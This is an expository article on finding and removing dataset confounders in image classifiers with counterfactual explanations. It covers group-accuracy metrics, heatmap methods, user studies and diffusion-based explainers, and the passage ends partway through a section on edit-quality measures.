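# Removing dataset confounders from image classifiers using counterfactual explanations

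## Confounders in image data and how their strength is measured

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into classes such as "blond" and "not blond". If nearly all the blond people in its training pictures are women, it may score well by sorting by sex instead of hair color, and then misclassify blond men. Counterfactual explanations can be used to find and fix such faults. An algorithm edits a picture until the classifier's prediction changes, which shows what the prediction depended on. The edited pictures can then be added to the training data with correct labels. One procedure based on this idea is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), published in 2023 by a group based mainly in Berlin. Testing it requires a measure of how strongly the misleading feature is associated with the label in the training data, and a way of scoring classifiers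 that reveals the fault.

### Why a classifier may rely on the wrong feature

The network is trained on labeled images. It predicts a label for each image, and an algorithm compares the predictions with the correct labels and adjusts the network's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the average error. After many passes over the images, the network usually gets nearly all of them right. Training uses only pixels and labels, with no information about why a label is correct, so using any feature that helps predict the labels will lower the error.

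The causal feature is the one that determines the correct label, which in the blond task is hair colour. A confounder is a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the person's sex. Much of the literature calls confounders "spurious features" or "shortcuts."

Researchers call a classifier that gets right answers by relying on a confounder a Clever Hans classifier, after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Their best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Delzer and Bender (2026), in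 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this case and a more worrying one, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The markers predicted the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

The Square dataset reduces the problem to two features. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a small square on a plain background, with some added noise. An image is labeled "dark" if the square's brightness is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "bright" otherwise. The background's brightness correlates with the label, while the square's position varies at random. Networks trained on these images tend to rely on the background. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, attribute this to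 both the background's correlation with the label and the large number of pixels it covers.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) give direct evidence that size matters in this way. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, they separate how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment they made images containing a circle and a square, let the colour of each shape carry information about the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. Since both shapes were informative, a statistically optimal classifier would use both, so they measured how far a network's reliance on the circle exceeded that classifier's. When both shapes predicted the label 90% of the time, the excess grew with the circle's size. With the size ratio fixed at four, the excess persisted even when the circle was the worse predictor. They also proved,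 for a simplified model of very wide two-layer networks, that the bias is absent when the network is linear and present when it uses a common nonlinear unit. Their experiments on synthetic data agree with this result, and also show the bias growing with the depth of the network.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme pattern on synthetic datasets, where networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature even when every complex feature predicted the label better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers a possible explanation by treating learning as compression, which favors the solution with the shortest combined length of the rule and the corrections it still needs. Classifying by background takes a short rule and few corrections. More data lengthen the list of corrections, and eventually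 a longer rule that finds and reads the small square gives a shorter total. Networks followed this course on the paper's semi-synthetic benchmark. By the same reasoning, if background and label always agree, the background rule never needs correcting, so more data of the same kind will not help.

### Four groups and a misleading score

A group is the set of images that share both a class and a confounder value, so two classes and two kinds of background give four groups. In Delzer and Bender's version of Square, dark squares are mostly on bright backgrounds and bright squares mostly on dark ones. Their training and validation data together contain 1,000 images, and the table shows them alongside a balanced set of the same size.

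| Group | Images in the skewed set | Images in a balanced set | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark square, bright background | 490 | 250 | right |
| Dark square, dark background | 10 | 250 | wrong |
| Bright square, bright background | 10 | 250 | wrong |
| Bright square, dark background | 490 | 250 | right |

A classifier that ignores the square and answers "dark" whenever the background is bright gets 980 of the 1,000 skewed images right, or 98%. On the balanced set it gets 500 right, no better than guessing. The groups with 10 images each, whose backgrounds contradict the usual pattern, are minority groups. Only these images could reveal the fault.

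A real network came very close to this. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on 800 of the images and kept 200 for validation. It classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly and 51.1% of a balanced test set of 1,600. Its five validation errors included all four validation images from minority groups, while it made no errors on the training images. Delzer and Bender attributed this to overfitting, because the training set had only sixteen exceptions, which the network could memorise while relying on the background for the rest.

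Validation does not detect this confounder because the validation images come from the same pool as the training images, and the background predicts the label equally well in both. Developers also use validation accuracy to choose among successive versions of a network. Delzer and Bender did this deliberately to obtain their faulty classifiers, training for up to 300 passes over the data and keeping the version with the highest validation accuracy.

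### The strength of the link

In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) control the link between confounder and label through the poisoning level α, the proportion of training images in which the two follow the usual pairing. With equally large classes, the confounder carries no information about the label at α = 0.5, and every training image follows the pairing at α = 1. The skewed Square set has α = 0.98.

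Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use a correlation parameter instead, here written ρ, and fix it at 0.96 in their main experiment. This is the same setting under another name. To see why, let y be +1 for a bright square and −1 for a dark one, and let b be +1 for a dark background and −1 for a bright one. The product yb is then +1 for every image that follows the pattern and −1 for every exception. If both classes are equally common and both backgrounds are too, y and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is simply the average of the product:

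ρ = α × (+1) + (1 − α) × (−1) = 2α − 1

With α = 0.98 this gives 0.96. Likewise, a correlation parameter of 0.6 means that confounder and label agree in 80% of the images. The published scores are consistent with "0.96" and "98%" describing the same setting, since the uncorrected classifiers in the "0.96" paper score the same as those in Delzer and Bender's "98%" study on all four datasets with an artificially set link.

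When α is close to 100%, a small change makes a large difference. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use 98% for some datasets and 100% for another in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They note that at 98% the remaining 2% of the images serve as counterexamples, whereas at 100% the training set contains no minority groups, so methods that give minority images more weight have no such images to use.

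The formula holds only in the balanced case. Delzer and Bender also built an asymmetric version of each artificially skewed dataset, with 25% of the images in each group of one class and a 49% to 1% division in the other. For Square this means that dark squares appear equally often on both backgrounds, while nearly all bright squares sit on bright ones. Bright backgrounds now make up 74% of the images, so b no longer has mean 0, and the general formula for the correlation of two binary variables has to take over:

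ρ = (0.25 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.49) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.26 × 0.74) ≈ −0.55

The minus sign means only that bright squares now go with bright backgrounds, and it depends on how the two values are coded. The magnitude of 0.55 is well below 0.96. (Plugging the 74% of images that follow the new pattern into 2α − 1 would wrongly give 0.48.) The weaker correlation can still be harmful. A classifier could answer "dark" on every dark background, read the square correctly on bright ones, and be right on 99% of these images while failing on every bright square with a dark background. The network that Delzer and Bender trained on this version misclassified nearly all such images.

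These papers call a training set "poisoned" when someone has selected or altered its images so that a confounder predicts the label. In computer security, the word means that an attacker has slipped manipulated examples into the training data. In a backdoor attack, for instance, those examples contain a hidden trigger, and the trained classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The experiments with confounders involve no attacker, and the labels always follow the causal feature. Bender and colleagues (2023) describe a backdoor as a particularly strong confounder, since the trigger has to override the real content of the image. An ordinary confounder appears alongside the causal feature and usually predicts the same label, which is part of the reason it goes unnoticed.

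### Scoring the groups separately

The remedy for a misleading overall score is to compute accuracy within each group first. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, so a group of 10 images counts as much as a group of 490. Worst group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of them. For the classifier that looks only at the background, the four accuracies are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which gives

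AGA = (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, and WGA = 0%.

Suppose a correction changes the four accuracies to 95%, 85%, 80% and 96%, in the order of the table above. AGA rises to 89% and WGA to 80%, but accuracy on the skewed set falls from 98% to about 95% because the corrected classifier makes a few more errors in the two large groups. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by ordinary validation accuracy would therefore keep the uncorrected one.

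Gain expresses such an improvement as a share of what was missing. In the definition of Bender and colleagues from 2026, it is the part of the distance to 100% AGA that a correction closes:

Gain = (AGA after − AGA before) / (100% − AGA before) = (89 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 78%

An improvement from 90% to 97.8% would also count as a Gain of 78%, although it is only 7.8 percentage points. An earlier version of the formula, in the 2025 paper on explainer design by Bender and colleagues, uses plain accuracy on test data without the artificial link. Both versions give the same result whenever the test groups are equally large. A negative Gain means the correction made the classifier worse.

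AGA can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls. One correction that Delzer and Bender applied to a hair-colour classifier raised AGA from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered WGA from 38.2% to 35.8%. A perfect score may also be unattainable. In the 2023 experiments on hair colour, even a classifier trained on data without the confounder's link to the label reached only 91%, probably because some people in the photographs are bald or wear hats. A correction that raised a classifier from 50% to 91% would have a Gain of 82%.

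AGA is harder to use in practice because it requires a label for each image's group, which people can only assign if they already know the confounder. It also requires enough images in every group. Delzer and Bender's validation sets contain two images per minority group, so misclassifying one of these images lowers AGA by 12.5 points. Their classifier for tumour tissue had an AGA of 75.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on the much larger test set.

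### The datasets that recur

Besides Square, four datasets of real photographs or microscope images recur in this research. Two of them come from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no annotations each. In CelebA Smiling, the task is to tell smiling from unsmiling faces, and the researchers add a watermark to the bottom right corner of every picture, mostly bold on smiling faces and mostly faint on the others. In CelebA Blond, the task is to classify hair colour, and the confounder is sex. Blond men are already rare in CelebA, and the researchers choose pictures to set how strongly hair colour is linked to sex. The 2023 experiments also concern hair colour but use artificial confounders: a copyright tag of varying opacity, a change in overall brightness, or a colour shift.

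Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. These experiments use images from two hospitals, one set with a pink cast and the other more purple, and the researchers select them so that hospital correlates with diagnosis. The follicle dataset contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, the structures in which egg cells mature. Follicles are classified as "primordial" or "growing" by the number of layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell. Counterfactual images revealed that follicle size is a confounder in this dataset.

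The table gives Delzer and Bender's results for classifiers before any correction, with the four artificially skewed datasets at α = 0.98.

| Dataset | Causal feature | Confounder | Validation accuracy | Test AGA | Test WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of the watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
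| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Sex | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue | Hospital staining | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Follicles | Layers of granulosa cells | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The same α harms performance by very different amounts depending on the task. Hair colour classification suffers least of the four skewed tasks. Delzer and Bender's explanation is that a network has to combine many cues to recognise a person's sex, such as beard, chin, eyebrows and makeup, whereas a background or a watermark is easy to read. This fits the work on availability. How much a classifier relies on the confounder therefore depends both on α, which describes the data, and on how hard the two features are to extract.

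Unlike in the other datasets, nobody strengthened the link between size and stage in the follicle images. The collection has 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, and 117 small and 459 large growing ones. Size and stage therefore agree in 82% of the images, and their correlation is about 0.62. The baseline is also less certain than for the other datasets. The 2025 paper on CFKD by Bender and colleagues reports an AGA of 65.9% for its uncorrected follicle classifier, while Delzer and Bender report 72.5%. The link is biological, since follicles grow as they mature. A classifier that relies on size would therefore still be right fairly often in a laboratory, which is less true of one that relies on a watermark. A low AGA on this dataset reflects performance on small growing and large primordial follicles more than the error rate on a typical slide.

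## What a counterfactual image shows about a classifier

Unlike group accuracies, a counterfactual explanation can reveal a confounder that nobody suspected. If the classifier puts image x in class c, the counterfactual is an edited image x′ = x + δ, where δ is a small change that makes the classifier put x′ in another chosen class c′. The edited image must also look like a real image of its kind. Without that requirement, the smallest change that flips a network's answer is often a faint pattern resembling noise. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, reveals nothing about the concepts the network relies on.

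A person can test a classifier by using an explainer, the algorithm that makes counterfactuals, to alter an image so that the classifier assigns it the other class. The person then compares the two images and decides whether the difference should have changed the label. The altered image is a true counterfactual if the causal feature changed, which makes the new class correct, and a false counterfactual if only a confounder changed, because the original label still holds.

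Delzer and Bender show a pair of each kind for their CelebA Smiling classifier, where the confounder is the watermark's opacity. In both cases the original was in the class "not smiling" and the explainer aimed for "smiling". One edit reshaped the mouth until the person smiled. The other left the face alone and made the watermark more opaque. For an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the possibilities are these:

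| Image | Face | Watermark | Classifier's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unsmiling | faint | not smiling | not smiling |
| True counterfactual | smiling | faint | smiling | smiling |
| False counterfactual | unsmiling | bold | smiling | not smiling |

The classifier mislabels the false counterfactual, which shows an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. Few training images belong to this minority group, so the counterfactual is worth adding to the training data with its correct label.

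A true counterfactual is some evidence that a classifier uses the intended feature, but does not prove it. If an edit adds a smile and also darkens the watermark, the image counts as true because the person now smiles, but either change might have flipped the classifier's prediction. A good explainer therefore changes one feature at a time.

A counterfactual edit can also show a more specific cue than the confounder's name suggests. For an uncorrected CelebA Blond classifier, Bender and colleagues' 2025 paper on CFKD shows counterfactuals that add or remove makeup instead of changing the hair. The classifier therefore probably used makeup as one of its cues, which the label "male" or "female" would not have revealed.

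### How the follicle confounder came to light

CFKD began with a problem in toxicology. To test whether a chemical harms reproduction, laboratories compare the ovaries of female rats born to treated and untreated mothers. International guidelines require them to count the primordial and growing follicles in slices of tissue, which takes highly trained staff a long time. An industrial partner gave Bender and colleagues a dataset of 1,600 rat follicles and a trained YOLO model, a network that locates and classifies objects in images. The model was highly accurate on its test set.

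A pathologist recognises a follicle by its round membrane and central nucleus, and a growing one by at least one extra layer of cube-shaped granulosa cells. Bender and colleagues produced heatmaps of the pixels that supported the detector's answers. If the detector worked the same way as a pathologist, the heatmaps should have highlighted the extra layer. They did not show this pattern, and the researchers could not tell from them what the detector was using instead.

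The researchers then blacked out the surroundings of each detected follicle, trained a separate classifier on these images, and generated counterfactuals for it. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the explainer enlarged it without adding granulosa cells. This false counterfactual pointed to a confounder that the heatmaps had not revealed. After the researchers corrected the classifier with CFKD, the counterfactuals changed the granulosa cells instead.

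The heatmaps came from the detector and the counterfactuals from the second classifier, so the two kinds of explanation are not fully comparable. The case shows that the second classifier relied on size. The detector may well have too, but nobody made counterfactuals for it. The black mask might even have made size easier to pick up, since a small follicle leaves more black around it. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected classifier, also trained on masked follicles, had low worst-group accuracy, which supports the finding about size.

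### What a heatmap can and cannot show

Bender and colleagues made their heatmaps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output score among the pixels of the image. It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

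R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to its input. If neuron j has a relevance of 5 and three neurons below it contributed 6, 3 and 1, they receive 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the original score. A pixel can also receive a negative value, which means it counted against the class.

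This works well when the confounder occupies its own region of the image. In Delzer and Bender's heatmaps for the watermark classifier, the watermark stands out. On one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" but the watermark counted against it, which explains how the classifier could misclassify such a face.

Size has no single location in an image. A classifier that measures a follicle and one that counts its cells may both depend on pixels all over the follicle, so their heatmaps could look much alike. A colour cast affects every pixel, so the heatmap may mark the whole image. Bender and colleagues point out that when a watermark varies in opacity, a marked corner does not establish whether the classifier responded to a bold watermark or a faint one. Their 2025 paper also lists shifts in position and features whose absence matters as problems for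 heatmaps, since a heatmap cannot highlight something that is not in the picture.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives an example with two face classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. Three heatmap methods, none of them LRP, marked the nose for both classifiers, but counterfactuals showed that the two responded in opposite ways.

A heatmap also doesn't show whether the marked feature determines the label or only occurs alongside it. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that clinicians may infer a medical mechanism from a heatmap where there is none. With a counterfactual, viewers must still make the same judgement themselves, but they have a specific change to judge.

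### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Each heatmap covers only one image, and a classifier that relies on a watermark may still produce sensible heatmaps for some images. Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is impractical. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their Clever Hans paper, groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group as a whole.

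SpRAy first computes a heatmap h for every image, then the similarity of each pair, for instance

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they diverge. The setting σ determines how quickly it falls. Usually each heatmap keeps only the links to its nearest neighbours. The similarities form a matrix S, and the next step is to find the eigenvectors of L = I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the row sums of S on its diagonal. To see why this helps, imagine two sets of heatmaps with no links between them. A vector with 1 for every heatmap in one set and 0 for the rest satisfies Lv = 0, so it is an eigenvector with the smallest possible eigenvalue, and it states which heatmaps belong together. If a few weak links join the sets, the eigenvectors still separate them approximately. Their entries give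 each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which a clustering algorithm or a person looking at a plot can divide into groups.

Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for zeros formed two clusters, one for images that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. SpRAy can also use relevance values from deeper layers of the network, where features that overlap in the image may be separate. It is therefore more likely to detect colour casts than a person looking at heatmaps.

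Many correction methods need group labels, which SpRAy's clusters can supply. In April 2026 Delzer and Bender measured how accurate these labels are. The table covers the minority groups in the four skewed datasets, at α = 0.98, and the two smaller groups in the follicle data. Accuracy here means the share of images assigned to a group that belong to it.

| Dataset | Group | Accuracy of SpRAy's labels |
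|---|---|---|
| Square | Dark square, dark background | 100% |
| Square | Bright square, bright background | 81.8% |
| CelebA Smiling | Unsmiling face, bold watermark | 20.0% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling face, faint watermark | 58.3% |
| CelebA Blond | Both minority groups | no usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue, rarer hospital | no usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue, rarer hospital | 72.7% |
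| Follicles | Large primordial | 76.1% |
| Follicles | Small growing | 63.4% |

On Square, only three of the 1,000 labels were wrong. The 20% on CelebA Smiling comes from a cluster of 30 images that included six of the dataset's ten unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. (The study's tables assign these labels to the version with α = 0.98, although its text lists that version among those without usable labels.) That 20% is still ten times the group's 2% share of all unsmiling faces. The cluster could be a useful clue for an investigator, but it is a poor set of labels for retraining.

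SpRAy's poor result surprised Delzer and Bender, because the original work on SpRAy had demonstrated the method on a watermark. In that work, the watermark was either present or absent, but here every image had one and only its opacity varied. The tiny minority groups also made the test harder. In Camelyon17, the clusters separated images with a black bar across part of the picture from those without one. In CelebA Blond, they often grouped images by background colour, which had probably become linked to hair colour by chance when the researchers selected their 1,000 images. SpRAy may therefore have found real confounders in these datasets but missed the ones under study.

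Even these results took considerable effort. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data. The network layer mattered most, with a middle layer working best for Square and the last layers for the other datasets. They also knew which confounder to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the results.

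### What a counterfactual can miss

One counterfactual shows only one way to change the class a classifier assigns to an image. A classifier might respond to both the mouth and the watermark. If the explainer changes only the mouth, a viewer could wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the watermark. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals per image with an explainer designed to make each new edit differ from earlier ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

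Some edits are hard to interpret. In one of the 2023 experiments on hair colour, Bender and colleagues used brightness as the confounder, adding up to 24 levels to every pixel of some images and subtracting up to 24 from the others, on a scale from 0 to 255. They set α to 1, so brightness and hair colour always agreed. They concede that in their published example it is not obvious what the explainer changed, either before or after the correction, even though accuracy on test data had improved. A person could still say whether the hair in the edited image was blond, which is the only answer CFKD needs, but could not learn from the image what the classifier relied on.

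The viewer must also know the subject, since almost anyone can judge a smile but few people can count layers of granulosa cells. In the same 2023 paper, a classifier for bowel tissue had to tell muscle from the connective tissue associated with cancer, and the confounder was the strength of a stain. CFKD improved the classifier's accuracy on test data in which stain strength was not linked to the label, but Bender and colleagues left open whether the new counterfactuals made medical sense.

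Someone who already suspects a confounder can run the test in the opposite direction, by editing the confounder and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained classifiers at ten levels of association between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken, then compared their predictions on original images and on versions edited to show another view. The comparison revealed a reliance on view that was not apparent from accuracy scores. Because the classifier does not guide these edits, the method can only test confounders that someone already suspects.

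### Whether people reach the right conclusion

There appears to be no direct evidence that people find confounders more often with counterfactuals than with heatmaps. The closest user studies either compared the two on a different task or tested whether people could find confounders but did not include heatmaps.

*GANterfactual* is of the former kind. It randomly assigned 118 people, few of whom had any experience in health care, to see counterfactuals, LRP heatmaps or patches highlighted by another method, LIME. Participants had to predict whether a classifier would diagnose pneumonia in each of 12 chest X-rays, half of which it had got wrong. People who saw counterfactuals predicted its answers more accurately than the others, by about one and a half standard deviations. They were also better at describing what the classifier relied on, which was cloudiness in the lungs. People who saw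 heatmaps often named organs or regions instead. Part of the advantage in prediction may come from the task, because a counterfactual moves the image towards the opposite class. If the edit clears the lungs, the classifier's original answer was probably pneumonia. Cloudiness is also a genuine sign of the disease, so the study did not test whether people would notice a confounder.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They created images of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in the position of their legs, and linked the animals' colour and the shape of their body parts to the class. Participants then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to a classifier trained on these images. One group saw counterfactuals, and another saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output. The researchers kept the answers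 of 62 people in the counterfactual group and 71 in the grid group, and the table shows the share of correct ratings in each.

| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the body parts | yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | no | 79.0% | 95.8% |
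| Posture | no | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias, which was the harder one to see in the grid. Many participants reasoned that colour could not matter because both kinds of animal came in both colours, and most of them missed the bias. The same mistake is easy to make with any confounder that has exceptions. But counterfactuals misled some participants about the background. The explainer had changed it very slightly along with the relevant features, and they took this as a sign that the background mattered.

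A third group saw explanations that highlighted image regions associated with concepts inside the network, the closest thing to a heatmap in the study. This group got only about 32% of the ratings right, when guessing would give 50%. Several participants said that the highlighting on an animal might refer to its colour, shape or rotation.

The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) concludes that heatmaps can help people detect bias, though the studies it covers consistently found them unhelpful for understanding why a classifier gets images wrong. The evidence for counterfactuals outside these experiments is also modest. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), counterfactuals made two radiologists slightly more confident in a network's correct positive findings than heatmaps alone did, but did not significantly change their confidence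 in its false alarms. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of house-price predictions, found no significant benefit from ordinary counterfactuals over no explanation, although counterfactuals that gave a range of values did help.

All these tasks require more of people than CFKD does, because its human judge only has to decide whether the edited image still belongs to its original class, not work out which features the classifier relies on. The retinal-imaging study *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* suggests that specialists can make such judgements on edited images. Five ophthalmologists sorted 20 real and 20 counterfactual photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased, and were right 81% of the time on the real ones and 78% on the counterfactuals. The study used too few images to rule out a considerably larger gap.

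## How the counterfactual images are generated

### Why editing pixels directly fails

The simplest way to make a counterfactual is to reverse the roles of training. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas the search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. Its gradient ∂f/∂x tells, for every pixel, how fast that probability rises as the pixel gets brighter. The search takes a small step of size η in this direction and repeats until the probability passes a chosen threshold:

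x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x

Searching directly over pixel values for an image that changes the classifier's prediction usually produces an adversarial example instead of a counterfactual. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CelebA. After the search, the classifier labels a dark-haired person blond with high confidence, but the hair looks the same as before, and the difference between the original and altered images resembles random noise.

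A rough calculation shows how such a small change can have such a large effect. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. A simple classifier might compute its score as a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each number by one brightness level out of 255, or about 0.004, in whichever direction raises the score would increase the score by 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 2. If the score is the log-odds of "blond", this is enough to raise the probability from 27% to 73%. Real networks are not linear, but they are approximately linear over very small steps.

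Dombrowski and colleagues explain the noise with the manifold hypothesis, which holds that realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface (the data manifold) within the space of all possible images. An image in the Square dataset has 4,096 pixels, but apart from the added noise, four numbers determine the image: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background and the two coordinates of the square's position. The training images all lie near this surface, so training did not constrain how the classifier responds in the thousands of directions that lead away from it. The classifier's gradient in those directions is more or less arbitrary, and the steepest path to a different prediction very probably leads off the surface.

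Their measurements on CelebA support this. Adversarial examples were no farther from the training images than the original photographs were when distance was measured in pixels, but they were clearly farther away when it was measured in the coordinates of a generative model, which follow the surface.

### Searching in a latent space

The remedy is to search only among realistic images. A generative model g turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image, and after good training almost any z gives a realistic one. The explainer first finds the z that reproduces the original image, then changes z instead of the pixels, with λ as the step size:

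z ← z + λ × ∂f(g(z))/∂z

With the same classifier, following the gradient in z changes the image differently from following it in x. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each latent number. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to z is Jᵀ∂f/∂x. A small step in z changes the image by J times that step, so a step along this gradient moves the image along JJᵀ∂f/∂x rather than ∂f/∂x.

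In a two-pixel example, realistic images vary by about 1 in the first pixel and by about 0.01 in the second, so a suitable generator is g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01 z₂). If the classifier's gradient is (1, 100), a search on pixels changes almost only the second pixel and soon leaves the realistic range. JJᵀ has the values 1 and 0.0001 on its diagonal, so the latent search moves along (1, 0.01) and changes almost only the first pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues prove more generally that the latent search stays on the data manifold if the generative model is well trained.

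Their preferred generator is a normalizing flow, a network that can run backwards because each of its layers is invertible. Every image corresponds to exactly one z, and no information is lost in either direction. Training maximises the average over the training images of

log q(x) = log q_Z(g⁻¹(x)) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

Here q_Z is a bell-shaped distribution over latent vectors. The first term favours flows that map training images to common values of z. The second accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space. Without it, the flow could score well by mapping every image close to the centre of the distribution.

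Bender and colleagues used this explainer in the first CFKD experiments in 2023, including the follicle experiment. They ran the search until the target class had a probability of 0.8, because an image right at the decision boundary would teach the classifier little.

However, Zeid and Bender (2026) point out in *SCE-LITE-HQ* that invertible models such as flows are limited in what they can represent and handle high resolutions poorly. The generator need not be exactly invertible. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested approximately invertible generators, which lose some detail but can handle larger images. According to *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), any generative model will work if its latent space is small and allows images to be encoded and edited accurately.

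### Diffusion models: ACE, DiME and FastDiME

Most newer explainers use diffusion models, which produce more realistic pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its training images are mixtures

x_t = a_t x + b_t ε

of a real image x and random noise ε. As the noise level t rises, a_t falls from 1 towards 0 and b_t rises from 0 towards 1. The network learns to predict ε from the mixture. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over T steps.

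The explainer ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, uses the diffusion model as a filter. Ha and Bender (2025) describe the steps in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*. ACE adds noise to the image up to an intermediate level and then removes it, which erases faint adversarial patterns but keeps features such as a smile or a dark background. ACE computes the classifier's gradient through this filter, so the search favours changes that the filter keeps. It also penalises distance from the original image. Finally, a procedure called RePaint restores the original pixels in parts of the image and blends the edges.

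DiME adds noise only once, at the start. It then removes the noise step by step and uses the classifier's gradient to push each step towards the target class. The classifier needs a clean image, but the image is still noisy during this process, so DiME has to finish the denoising at every step to compute the gradient. With 100 steps, this takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 denoising operations.

FastDiME avoids most of this work by solving the mixing formula for the clean image:

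x̂ = (x_t − b_t × predicted noise) / a_t

This estimate is crude when noise is high, but it takes one operation per step, or 100 in total. FastDiME also uses a mask to keep parts of the original image in place. In the 2026 tests by Bender and colleagues, FastDiME produced 2.4 counterfactuals per second for Square on one high-end graphics processor. DiME and ACE produced about 0.03 per second, so 1,000 counterfactuals would take more than nine hours.

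### Measuring the quality of an edit

A realistic counterfactual image can still be misleading. In their 2025 paper on explainer design, Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier also has small irregularities along the data manifold. An explainer that stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes may have found one of these irregularities, which reveals little about how the classifier generally decides. The paper also proposes several measures of quality.

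The flip rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier's answer changes. To check whether a flip depends on an irregularity, the researchers train a second classifier to imitate the first, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that also flip the second classifier. The non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR) is the share of all attempts that flip both classifiers, so it is roughly the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate. If an explainer flips 48.5% of images and 41.4% of those flips also flip the second classifier, its NAFR is about 20%.

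The other two measures need a short description of each image in meaningful numbers, such as the four factors behind a Square image or scores for the 40 CelebA attributes. Let Δ be the difference between the descriptions of the original and the counterfactual. Sparsity measures how far the edit concentrates on one of these numbers:

Sparsity = 1 − (mean of |Δ| without its largest entry) / (largest entry of |Δ|)

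If an edit changes the background's brightness by 0.6 and each of the other three factors by 0.03, its sparsity is 95%. Diversity compares two counterfactuals of the same image:

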